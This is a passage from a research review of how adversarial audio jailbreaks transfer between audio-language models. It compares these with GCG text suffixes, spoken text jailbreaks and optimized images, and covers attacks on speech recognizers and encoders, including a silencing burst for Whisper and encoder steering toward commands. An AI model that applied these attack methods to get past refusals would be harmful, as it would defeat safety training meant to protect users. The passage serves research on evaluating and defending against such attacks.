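Several other optimization studies report high success on more than one model, but this does not by itself show transfer. *AdvWave* (2024) covers SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni, and reports near-perfect success within 30 queries on the speech interface of GPT-4o, a closed model. In the GPT-4o attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request using a judge's feedback on GPT-4o's answers, and a speech synthesizer converts each version to audio. This is not a transfer attack, because it does not reuse audio from an open model.

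*Sparse Tokens Suffice*, a 2026 paper, examines how much of a recording an attacker needs to change. Its method keeps only the gradients for the stretches of sound that affect the model most. On Qwen3-Omni, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with a quarter of the audio tokens, against 87% with all of them. Like the results for 48 bands in *GRM*, this shows that an attacker can leave much of the audio unchanged with little or no loss of success on the surrogate. But if Wang and colleagues are right that broader perturbations transfer better, these attacks could succeed less often on other models, which a white-box rate would not show.

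The transfer of joint attacks would be even harder to interpret. In JAMA, the attacker optimizes a text suffix and an audio perturbation together. *Joint Audio-Text Jailbreak*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's collection of known weaknesses, lists Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemma 3n as the models in the study. If such a pair worked on a new model, the suffix alone might be responsible. A transfer test would therefore have to include the suffix alone and the audio alone.

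Some tests transfer attacks between models but involve no optimized sound. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) examines written jailbreaks that a synthetic voice reads aloud, including their transfer between models. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also optimized text on LLaMA-2-7B, a text-only model, and played it as speech to all four audio-language models. With AutoDAN, a method that produces fluent text, the success rate ranged from 52.88% to 92.31%. On MERaLiON-2 it was 88.46%, well above the 70.19% for the perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni, but on LLaMA-Omni2 it was lower, at 52.88%.

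### The transfer tests side by side

The table includes Gupta and colleagues to show how reuse on one model differs from transfer.

| Study | Surrogates | Targets | Perturbation | Requests counted | Baseline | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | Four in-house models | The other three, and SpeechGPT | Sample-specific | 292 to 351 recordings first answered safely (158 for SpeechGPT) | White noise, three tries | Claude 2.1 | 0.0% to 19.5% in-house; 6.3% and 10.4% on SpeechGPT |
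| Chen and colleagues | Models with continuous input | Other models, including some with discrete tokens | Includes universal | Requests that fail without an attack | Exclusion of requests that succeed anyway | HarmBench classifier, or a match with the chosen opening | 0.0% to 53.9% of trials with harmful requests, depending on the surrogate and target |
| Wang and colleagues | Four public models | The other three | Universal, on the spectrogram | All 104 test requests | Plain recordings, 6.73% to 25.96% | Llama Guard 3 | 71.15% and 70.19% from Qwen2.5-Omni; usually a marked drop elsewhere |
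| Gupta and colleagues | SALMONN-7B | The same model | Universal, one second long | 60 refused requests | Random noise, 8% | Mixtral, with checks by hand | 28.3% on new recordings; no other model tested |

The rates in the last column do not form a trend over time. Besides the differences in the table, *GRM* uses stronger perturbations than SpeechGuard and pairs them with a written instruction, and either change could have raised the rate.

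Selective reporting could make transfer look more common than it is. The two highest of Peri and colleagues' twelve in-house rates average almost 19%. If they had published only those two, transfer would have looked more than twice as common as it was. The 71.15% and 70.19% in *GRM* could mislead readers in the same way if quoted alone. Wang and colleagues present them as exceptions, but they are the figures other papers are most likely to cite.

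The highest rate may matter to an attacker, who can simply use Qwen2.5-Omni if they know in advance that it is the best surrogate. But an attacker who has to find this out by trying several surrogates on the target gets several attempts per request, so a fair comparison would allow the same number of random edits or plain repetitions.

Missing transfer tests are harder to correct for. A team that reports only white-box rates may never have tried another model, or may have tried one, failed and left the result out. Gupta and colleagues explicitly leave transfer to later work, so there is no sign that they omitted a failed test. If other teams omit failed tests, the published transfer rates come disproportionately from attacks that transfer.

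The choice of attack settings can also distort the ratio of transfer to white-box success. Wang and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing settings such as the number of frequency bands. If they chose these settings by their success on the 104 test requests, the white-box rates are somewhat too high. The transfer rates would be inflated less, because the settings were tuned to the surrogate, so the measured drop in success between models would be slightly larger than the real one.

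## Comparison with text suffixes and image jailbreaks

Researchers often cite text suffixes as jailbreaks that transfer between models and optimized images as jailbreaks that don't. Audio carries words, as text does, and an attacker can change it by tiny amounts, as with an image.

Two experiments compare audio with text. In the first, researchers optimize a suffix on one text model and test it in writing on another, which measures how well text attacks transfer. In the second, a synthetic voice reads a text jailbreak aloud to an audio-language model, so the attack must also still work after it is converted to sound.

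### Text suffixes between text models

GCG builds a suffix by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply affirmatively. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and found suffixes on open models that also jailbroke the closed models GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) disputed how general such attacks are.

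Optimizing on several surrogates at once is a common way to improve transfer. *ASETF* (2024) optimized suffixes on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together, then tested them on three other open models. The transferred suffixes succeeded much less often than suffixes optimized directly on those models, even though two of the three were larger versions of the surrogates.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models by running GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5, and suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Within a single model, some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but succeeded on others.

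To explain these differences, the team used the *refusal direction*, the average difference between a model's internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If *v* is this direction, the "push" of a suffix is

$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}},\, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}},\, v\rangle$$

where *a* is the vector of activations at the end of the prompt. A large push means that the suffix makes the prompt look much less like something to refuse. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that lay less strongly along *v* to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions also helped, but less consistently.

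Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix for one would work on the other. Within each model, it explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Also accounting for which request and suffix were used raised this to between 61% and 79%. If audio perturbations vary in a similar way, the single-perturbation rates from Wang and colleagues are even less certain.

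*Snare* (2026) also found uneven transfer. Among suffixes optimized on three open surrogate models, those from Llama-3-8B transferred best to models with other architectures. Suffixes that worked on a base model never worked on a version of it fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. But the fine-tuned versions include the paper's own defence against suffixes, so this result does not show how well suffixes transfer to ordinary fine-tuned models.

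Chen and colleagues measured transfer between more closely related models, from a text model to an audio-language model built on it. They optimized GCG suffixes on the text model in each of four systems, then sent them to the complete system as text and as synthetic speech. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Target model | Written request | Written, with suffix | Spoken request | Spoken, with suffix |
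|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 2 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| SpeechGPT | 40 | 40 | 16 | 35 |
| FunAudioLLM (cascaded) | 10 | 49 | 24 | 15 |

As text, the suffix added 14 percentage points on Mini-Omni, 6 on Qwen2-Audio and none on SpeechGPT. It added 39 points on FunAudioLLM, but FunAudioLLM is a cascaded system, and these typically use a separately trained language model. If FunAudioLLM runs its backbone unchanged, its 49% is a white-box rate. The differences between models are rough because the test used only 50 requests. Some of the suffix percentages are odd numbers, which 50 requests cannot produce, so those columns must be based on a different count.

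These modest rates are compatible with the famous successes on closed models, partly because text attackers can try many suffixes with little effort. The audio tests by Peri and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues didn't use many candidates per request or several surrogates at once, so a fair comparison would be with the rates for a single suffix from a single surrogate.

### Text jailbreaks read aloud

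Chen and colleagues tested four other text jailbreaks alongside GCG. These were longer, readable prompts that used devices such as role play, nested stories, worked examples and translation. Across three end-to-end audio-language models, the five attacks averaged 9.1% when spoken and 42.7% when written. The team describes the second figure as a result for text models, but it comes from the same three models given written input.

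GCG does not contribute to the drop. Its average success on the three models was 21% in writing and 24% in speech. The success rate of the four readable attacks fell from 48% in writing to 5% in speech, below the 13% for plain spoken requests with no jailbreak.

The main cause seems to be length. The readable prompts averaged 118 to 497 tokens as text. Read aloud, they averaged 41 to 136 seconds and took up 1,175 to 4,082 audio tokens. Whisper encoders accept 30 seconds, and SpeechGPT's tokenizer has a limit of 512 tokens, so the end of the prompt can get lost. In one example, the prompt gave a worked question and answer before the real request, and Qwen2-Audio answered the worked question.

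The cascaded FunAudioLLM is a useful check because its language model receives only a transcript. The four readable attacks averaged 92% success on it in speech and 90.5% in writing, so the synthetic voice itself did little to weaken them. Length doesn't explain every result, since the nested-story prompt averaged 41 seconds and still succeeded 58% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. The effect of a cut-off presumably depends on where the request comes in the recording.

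GCG suffixes are short enough but hard to pronounce. On average, 7% of a suffix was punctuation, which a synthetic voice does not read out. Whisper transcribed the spoken suffixes with a word error rate of 49%. This fits the result on FunAudioLLM, where the suffix raised success from 10% to 49% in writing but reduced it from 24% to 15% in speech.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GCG does better on end-to-end models because these models do not depend on a transcript. But their table is little evidence that the optimized tokens cause the success in speech. On SpeechGPT, the suffix added nothing as text and 19 points when spoken. On Mini-Omni, it added 14 points as text and only 1 when spoken. Any string of odd syllables after a request may be able to disrupt a refusal. Reading out a random token string of the same length would test this.

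The spoken baselines in *AdvWave* show a similar effect for GCG but a very different one for readable text. *AdvWave* optimized text jailbreaks on language models from the same families as the targets' backbones, then converted them to speech. Besides GCG, it used BEAST, which finds more fluent suffixes, and AutoDAN, which rewrites long, readable prompts. The table gives success rates in percent on 520 requests, as judged by a language model.

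| Target model | Plain speech | GCG | BEAST | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama-Omni | 52.3 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 24.2 |
| Average | 19.7 | 26.2 | 22.9 | 32.2 |

AutoDAN's average combines very different results, with a near-total failure on SpeechGPT, a loss on Llama-Omni and a large gain on Qwen2-Audio. Spoken AutoDAN prompts also succeeded more than half the time on all four models that Wang and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that text jailbreaks barely work after conversion to speech therefore holds for the long prompts they tested, but not for readable jailbreaks in general.

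The measured success rate also depends on the judge. *AdvWave* scored the answers a second way, counting any answer without a phrase from a list of refusals as a success. By that measure, AutoDAN succeeded 95.7% of the time on Llama-Omni, compared with 24.2% under the language-model judge. Most of the answers that contained no refusal phrase were apparently harmless or off topic.

The same study played spoken text jailbreaks and audio optimized on SpeechGPT to GPT-4o's speech interface and reports low success for both. Direct comparisons of the two on one target are rare, and this one produced no clear winner. Results for spoken text on GPT-4o also depend heavily on the requests. On a second set of requests, covering eleven categories of harm, spoken AutoDAN prompts succeeded 47.0% of the time (13.3% to 83.3% depending on the category), compared with 8.2% for plain speech.

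### Optimized images

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, are built much like audio-language models with continuous input, with an image encoder in place of the audio encoder and a "connector" in place of the adapter. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied transfer among more than 40 open models of this kind, including 18 they built. The models differed in their image encoders and backbones, which included Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

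Each optimized image was universal, meaning the team trained it to elicit harmful answers to many different written requests, and they tested it on requests not used in training. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The team compared each optimized image with its starting image, so answers that a model would have given anyway did not count as evidence of transfer.

The team first optimized images on 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke its surrogate, but none transferred clearly to any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language backbone. Safety training of the backbone made no difference either. The team then optimized single images on groups of eight models. These images jailbroke all eight surrogates but failed on every model outside the group, even after much longer optimization.

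Schaeffer and colleagues then tested easier cases, using four models with the same encoder, the same backbone and the same random starting values in the connector. One model, the surrogate, had trained on a single dataset, and the others had trained on that dataset plus more data. An image optimized on the surrogate raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate itself. If the surrogate also started near 15%, between a third and three fifths of the gain transferred. The score measures how harmful and useful the answers are, so it is not directly comparable with a share of jailbroken requests.

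Further training gradually weakened the effect. The team optimized an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tested that image on later versions of the same model. By the third pass through the data, the score had fallen to about 40%, close to the model's 30% without an attack.

An image jailbreak optimized on a model whose connector and backbone were trained together from the start failed completely on an otherwise identical model whose connector was first trained alone. Schaeffer and colleagues liken this early training to giving the connector different starting values, and conclude that the way image vectors enter the backbone is critical to transfer.

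Optimizing on eight close relatives of a target, by contrast, raised the score on that target almost to its maximum, except again for the model whose connector was first trained alone. Transfer between vision-language models is therefore possible, but the attacker needs surrogates much closer to the target than two unrelated public models are likely to be. The team does not define "highly similar" mathematically, so the result cannot be used to predict which other pairs are close enough.

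Earlier image studies disagreed about transfer. A table by Schaeffer and colleagues lists four studies that found it, four that did not and two with mixed results. Some of the successful attacks aimed to make a model give wrong descriptions or labels rather than comply with a harmful request.

Niu and colleagues (2024) claimed transfer of image jailbreaks, on some of the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues question the result for reasons that also apply to audio. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not start with a listed refusal phrase as a success, and they did not report success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the target one of the published example requests without any image, the target gave almost the same harmful answer. They also found that the randomness in the models' word choice could alone shift success rates by 10 percentage points in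 either direction.

### Why continuous inputs may transfer less

One explanation is that models trained on similar text are likely to associate similar things with the parts of a text suffix. The vectors that an adapter or connector produces have no such shared meaning because each model learns its own mapping, so a pattern that moves one backbone towards compliance may do nothing in another. The failed transfer between models with differently trained connectors supports this explanation.

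But differences between vectors cannot be the whole reason, because the attacker changes the sound and not the vectors. Suppose that *h*(*x*) is the adapter output for a recording *x*, and *B* is the backbone that turns it into an answer. A second model could multiply all its vectors by an invertible matrix *Q* and have a backbone that undoes the change:

$$B'\big(Q\,h(x)\big) = B\big(Q^{-1}Q\,h(x)\big) = B\big(h(x)\big)$$

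The two models would use different vectors but give the same answer to every recording, so every audio jailbreak would transfer. Transfer fails only if the models' overall mapping from audio to answer differs for the perturbation. Models that agree on ordinary speech may still disagree on an optimized perturbation, because training does little to make them respond alike to such unusual sounds.

Discrete audio tokens don't necessarily give models a shared vocabulary. Each SpeechGPT token is the ID of a cluster that its developers computed from sound features, and another model's clusters can divide the same sounds differently. If a shared vocabulary helps text suffixes transfer, audio jailbreaks should transfer better between discrete models that use the same tokenizer than between those that don't.

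As a second explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens allows roughly 10^100 combinations, while an image of the size they used allows roughly 10^2,000,000. With so many options, the optimizer can easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

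Audio is closer to images than to text by the same count. Five seconds of sound has 80,000 samples, and at 16 bits each sample can take 65,536 values, so there are about 10³⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible recordings. Even an attacker who could only leave each sample alone or move it one step up or down would have about 10³⁸⁰⁰⁰ options.

But these counts alone predict little about transfer, which depends on how many of the inputs that jailbreak the surrogate also jailbreak the target. The images that transferred between closely related models had as much freedom as those that failed to transfer between unrelated ones. In the audio test by Wang and colleagues, the perturbation with the most freedom, covering all 128 frequency bands, transferred best. The explanation predicts the opposite, although the surrogate also differed.

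Requiring one perturbation to work on many requests leaves less freedom in choosing it, but the images that failed to transfer already met this requirement. Requiring them to work on eight surrogate models did not help either, unless those models closely resembled the target. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest other constraints or a different optimization method.

A third explanation, the strength of the attack, applies to any type of input. Ball and colleagues found that text suffixes that pushed the model further away from refusal transferred more often. Early stopping may produce only a small push, which could help explain the low transfer rates that Peri and colleagues found. Researchers could check this by measuring how far each audio perturbation pushes the surrogate and the target away from refusal, then comparing those measurements with the target's answer.

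### Whether the rates support a ranking

Audio jailbreaks transfer better or worse than text suffixes, depending on which studies one compares. Peri and colleagues found audio transfer rates of at most 19.5% among their own models, while the best perturbation from Wang and colleagues reached about 70% on two targets. For text, Chen and colleagues moved GCG suffixes from a backbone to an end-to-end model built on it and allowed ten attempts per request. The suffixes succeeded on 8% to 40% of requests, but the 40% was no higher than the rate without a suffix.

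The evidence that images transfer less than audio is somewhat stronger, but it comes largely from one exceptional perturbation. Wang et al. tested universal audio perturbations, and Schaeffer et al. universal image perturbations, on 104 held-out AdvBench requests. The audio perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded on other models far more often than plain recordings did, while the images stayed near their baseline on every unrelated model. Substantial transfer between public models is therefore possible even when the input is continuous.

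The two tests still differ in ways that favour audio. Wang and colleagues paired the audio with a written instruction, and their scoring with Llama Guard 3 did not require answers to be useful. They also tested only four models, all with the same encoder, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models with several encoders. The audio rates might fall under the conditions of the image study, and some images might transfer if paired with a written instruction.

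A much fairer test would use two models that both accept text, sound and images. Researchers could optimize a suffix, a recording and an image on one model for the same requests, then try each on the other model the same number of times. The same judge would score every attempt, and a random suffix, recording and image would serve as controls. Repeating this with several pairs of models would show whether the type of input affects transfer more than the choice of models.

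## Transfer tests on speech encoders and recognizers

If a perturbation does not change the output of a second model's encoder, the backbone receives the same vectors as for the plain recording, so the jailbreak cannot transfer. Researchers can check this without harmful requests by running perturbed audio through a speech recognition model or by comparing encoder outputs directly. These tests need no judge and often cover a thousand recordings or more.

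The criterion for success depends on the attacker's goal. An *untargeted* attack on a recognizer makes the correct transcript less likely and succeeds with any wrong transcript. A *targeted* attack has to produce one chosen output. A jailbreak falls between these because it succeeds with any of the many answers that comply with the request.

### A sound that silences Whisper

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) optimized a 0.64-second burst of sound that stops Whisper from transcribing the speech after it. Whisper ends every transcript with an end-of-text marker. The burst makes this marker the most likely first token, so the transcript is empty. The team made a separate burst for each of eight Whisper models, up to the medium size, and played it before 2,939 new recordings. Each burst made its own model return an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings, while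 a random burst had no effect.

The team then tested the burst made for the tiny model on the base, small and medium models, and the burst made for the medium model on the three smaller ones. All six success rates were 0.0%. Neither burst shortened the transcripts, which averaged 17 to 18 words with or without it.

Optimizing one burst on several models at once helped only partly. The best burst for four English-only models silenced the tiny model on 95.1% of recordings and the medium model on 98.3%, but it never silenced the base or small model.

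Raina and colleagues blame the marker itself. A word like "zoo" has a sound, which every Whisper model learns. The end-of-text marker has none, so each model may respond to a different noise. To check this, the team compared how two models, *m* and *n*, place a token *r* among the tokens that do have a sound:

$$s(r) = \lVert \rho_m(r) - \rho_n(r) \rVert_2$$

Here *ρ*(*r*) lists the cosine similarities between the model's vector for *r* and its vectors for all tokens with a sound. The team expects a shared silencing sound to exist if the marker's *s* is at most two standard deviations above the average *s* for ordinary tokens.

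This criterion predicts the results poorly. Five of the six tested pairs meet it, yet none showed any transfer. The English-only tiny and medium models fail it, with a distance of 9.14 against a limit of about 5.9, but the jointly optimized burst silenced both. A sound that works on two models can therefore exist even when optimizing on one of them doesn't find it.

### Spoiled transcripts

Untargeted attacks have crossed between recognizers more often. Three studies from 2026 measured this with quite different methods.

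Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attack live speech in *Hearing the Unspoken*. Their generator network takes the first seconds of a sentence and a language model's prediction of the next words, and produces a perturbation for three seconds of the speech that follows. The perturbation has one hundredth of the speech's energy. They trained the generator on either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, recognizers that take in the raw waveform and label each short frame of sound.

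In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a recording's features rather than adding noise to its waveform. They convert the recording into the features of WavLM, a network trained on unlabelled speech, and shift these features using gradients from Whisper-small. A vocoder then turns the shifted features back into sound.

In *TransferBreaker* (2026), Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues perturbed recordings using the gradients of four public recognizers, two of them Whisper models. They then tested the perturbed recordings on versions of these surrogates that they had fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The speech has at least 500 times the energy of the perturbation.

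The table gives word error rates in percent under attack. A rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Study | Surrogate | Target | On the surrogate | On the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (average of 12 settings) | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Xie and colleagues (average of 12 settings) | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| Xie and colleagues (average of 12 settings) | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 21.4 | 4.4 |
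| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 75.4 | 53.0 |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | HuBERT | 75.4 | 39.8 |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | wav2vec 2.0 | 75.4 | 42.1 |
| Nafez and colleagues (average of 12 model and language pairs) | Public recognizer | Fine-tuned version | 136.0 | 92.6 |

In the test by Xie and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT got about 2% of words wrong without an attack, and Whisper-small about 4%. Perturbations transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT raised the error rate to roughly four times that level or more, but those transferred to Whisper had almost no effect. Three variants of the attack, including a universal perturbation, did no better on Whisper, where word error rates averaged between 4.4% and 4.6%.

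Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's design. Whisper reads a spectrogram instead of the raw waveform, and its decoder uses the surrounding words to fill in unclear ones. However, they did not train their generator on Whisper, so there is no white-box rate for comparison. Whisper does not resist quiet perturbations in general. In *TransferBreaker*, even quieter ones made with Whisper's own gradients pushed both Whisper models above 100% word error in all three languages.

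Audio that Liao and colleagues made on Whisper-small transferred in the other direction, to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, so the design difference is not an absolute barrier that way either. They attribute the transfer to the features, which represent speech sounds that all recognizers rely on. Ordinary waveform attacks made on Whisper-small mostly transferred poorly to the same two models, which supports this explanation. Rebuilding the recordings was not enough to cause the errors, because audio rebuilt without the attack objective had a word error rate of only 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the originals on Whisper-small. People who transcribed the attack audio had a word error rate of 5.47%.

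Of the three, *TransferBreaker* comes closest to testing audio-language models, whose developers often start from a Whisper encoder and train it further. The attack raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned recognizers from 16.4% to 92.6%, an increase of 76 percentage points. The increase on the public recognizers was about 111 points, so the attack kept roughly two thirds of its effect after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models kept the whole recognizer, whereas an audio-language model replaces Whisper's decoder with an adapter and a backbone.

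Attacks also do not always transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base model. When Nafez and colleagues included perturbed recordings in the fine-tuning and trained the model to encode them like clean ones, the average word error rate under the same attack fell to 27.8%. An attacker who knows the defence can train a new surrogate with it, which raised the word error rate of the defended Polish version of Whisper-medium from 24.2% to 44.1%.

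### Changes in the encoder's output

A transcript is an indirect measure of the encoder, because a good decoder may still write the right words when the encoder's output has changed. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, measured the change itself. For an encoder *f*, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for the plain and the perturbed recording:

$$\cos\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+\delta)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x+\delta)\rVert}$$

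The similarity is 1 if the perturbation leaves the output's direction unchanged, and it falls as the direction changes. The team optimized universal perturbations to lower this similarity on the encoders of VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, three models that take video, sound and text. They also measured the effect on PANN, a separate network for recognizing sounds.

| Encoder measured | Perturbation from VideoLLaMA2 | Perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni | Perturbation from Qwen3-Omni |
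|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | (0.50) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | (0.74) | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | (0.93) |
| PANN | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Values in parentheses are for the attacked encoder. Hussain and colleagues report that the VideoLLaMA2 perturbation lowered similarity to 0.50 on its own encoder but only to between 0.62 and 0.75 on the others. They conclude that such perturbations are specific to one encoder. Their comparison takes the two Qwen values from a row of the table and the PANN value from a column. PANN has a row but no column, so the columns are most likely the attacked encoders, as labelled here. If so, the values for the other encoders are 0.77, 0.96 and 0.62.

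Read this way, the table only partly supports their conclusion. VideoLLaMA2's encoder responds most to its own perturbation. But Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder responds about equally to all three, as it might to any noise, and the perturbation from Qwen3-Omni changes every other encoder more than Qwen3-Omni's own. Some encoders may be more sensitive than others, and testing each with random noise of the same loudness would give a baseline. Cosine similarity also doesn't show the direction of the change, and two encoders can shift by the same amount but affect their backbones differently.

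The team measured transfer between complete models with a different attack, which lowers the probability of the correct answer to a question about a video. The success rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. The perturbation optimized on VideoLLaMA2 had a success rate of 10.27% on VideoLLaMA2 itself, 4.61% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.62% on Qwen3-Omni. The perturbations optimized on the two Qwen models had rates of only 5.10% and 4.40% on those same models, so there was little effect to transfer. Their rates on other models ranged from 1.12% to 3.80%.

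The encoder attack was far stronger on VideoLLaMA2, where it succeeded 89.12% of the time on the kind of video it was optimized for. The same perturbation succeeded only 12.92% of the time when that model was given videos of musical performances. A perturbation this dependent on the type of sound may fail on another model for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

### Steering the encoder to a chosen command

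A stronger form of control is to give the encoder's output a chosen value. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, did this with Qwen2-Audio. They synthesized a spoken command, recorded the encoder's output for it, and searched for a universal perturbation that makes the output for any recording resemble the output for the command. With *h*ₜ for the encoder's vector at time step *t*, *g*ₜ for the command's vector and *T* for the number of steps, they minimized

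$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-\cos(h_t,\, g_t)\big)$$

averaged over many recordings. The optimization needs gradients from the encoder but none from the backbone.

The team tested three commands on 1,000 recordings from each of three new datasets. An attack succeeded if the model's output matched the command, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. For the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", they also accepted common misspellings of the name. Average success was 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen", while random noise never succeeded.

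Ziv and colleagues argue that the attack threatens other systems because many developers reuse the same open encoders. They did not test a second model, and by "transfer" they mean success on new datasets. If another model used the same encoder without training it further, its adapter would receive the same vectors, so the perturbed recording would resemble the spoken command there too. Their experiment gives no evidence about encoders that developers have trained further.

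It also includes no refusals. Getting the model to output a command is different from getting it to comply with a harmful request. A perturbation that perfectly imitated a harmful spoken request would affect the backbone the same way as the request itself, which safety training teaches models to refuse. To get past a refusal this way, an attacker would have to imitate audio that already jailbreaks the model.

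### Why a spoiled transcript is not a broken refusal

Nafez and colleagues describe transfer with an approximation for small perturbations that also helps explain why the goal matters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x) + \langle \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x),\, \delta\rangle$$

In their attack, the loss *ℒ* is the cross-entropy of the correct transcript, which the attacker wants to raise. The attacker chooses *δ* from the surrogate's gradient, so the attack transfers to the extent that the target's gradient points the same way. In a jailbreak, *ℒ* is the cross-entropy of the affirmative opening, which the attacker wants to lower. This loss has a different gradient, so two models can have similar gradients for the transcription loss but not for the jailbreak loss.

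An untargeted attack also has far more ways to succeed than a targeted one. One perturbation in *SOUNDBREAK*, optimized on VideoLLaMA2 to make correct answers less likely, had a 98.20% success rate against the speech recognizer Whisper-large-v2. The same type of attack changed only about a tenth of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers. The perturbation was much louder than the original sound, and VideoLLaMA2 could still use the video, so the two rates measure very different tasks. Hussain and colleagues conclude that recognizers respond mainly to the amount of distortion. A targeted attack cannot succeed through distortion alone, and Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Abdullah and colleagues that found targeted attacks unlikely to transfer between real-world recognizers.

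Spoiling the speech can even work against a jailbreak, because the backbone has to recognize the harmful request before it can answer it.

Conversely, the failure of wav2vec 2.0 perturbations to spoil Whisper's transcripts does not rule out jailbreak transfer between models with those encoders. A perturbation can break refusals and leave transcripts almost intact, as MERaLiON-2's own perturbation did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

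## Whether a shared encoder or language backbone predicts transfer

Two audio-language models can share an audio encoder, a language backbone, or both. If either part predicted transfer, an attacker could choose a surrogate from the target's published description. In SpeechGuard, Peri and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and varied the backbone. Wang and colleagues tested four public models with the same type of encoder, and Chen and colleagues tested ten public models with a mix of encoders and backbones. A shared backbone helped slightly in SpeechGuard, and one pair of closely related models stands out in Chen and colleagues' results. In both studies, the choice of target mattered much more.

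### Which parts the models share

The transfer studies identify most models by name and describe only some of their parts.

| Models | Audio encoder | Language backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Two SpeechGuard models | Frozen Conformer | Flan-T5-XL |
| Two SpeechGuard models | The same frozen Conformer | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, LLaMA-Omni2 | Whisper-large-v3 | Unspecified (7-billion-parameter models) |
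| MERaLiON-2 | Whisper-large-v3 | Unspecified (10-billion-parameter model) |
| SALMONN | Whisper and a second encoder for non-speech sounds | Vicuna |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous output | Llama |
| SpeechGPT | HuBERT, followed by a quantizer | Llama-7B |
| ICHIGO | Discrete tokens | Probably Llama 3 |

The entry for ICHIGO is an inference from its earlier name, Llama3-s, under which Chen and colleagues cite it.

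Two models with the same encoder name may still have different weights if a developer trained its copy further. The frozen encoders in SpeechGuard are identical. SpeechGuard also froze the backbones and trained LoRA weights and an adapter, which together had about 27 million parameters for a Flan-T5 model and 66 million for a Mistral model. Apart from Mistral-FT's extra safety training, SpeechGuard models with the same backbone therefore have more in common than most pairs of public models.

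### One encoder with two backbones

For each SpeechGuard target, the table shows the transfer rate (%) for audio from the other model with the same backbone and the average rate for audio from the two models with a different backbone.

| Target | Same backbone | Different backbone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, one-stage | 3.7 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, two-stage | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral | 19.5 | 16.0 | 3.5 |
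| Mistral-FT | 11.9 | 9.1 | 2.8 |

The same-backbone surrogate came first on all four targets. If the backbone made no difference and each of the three surrogates were equally likely to come first, this would happen in about one in 81 experiments.

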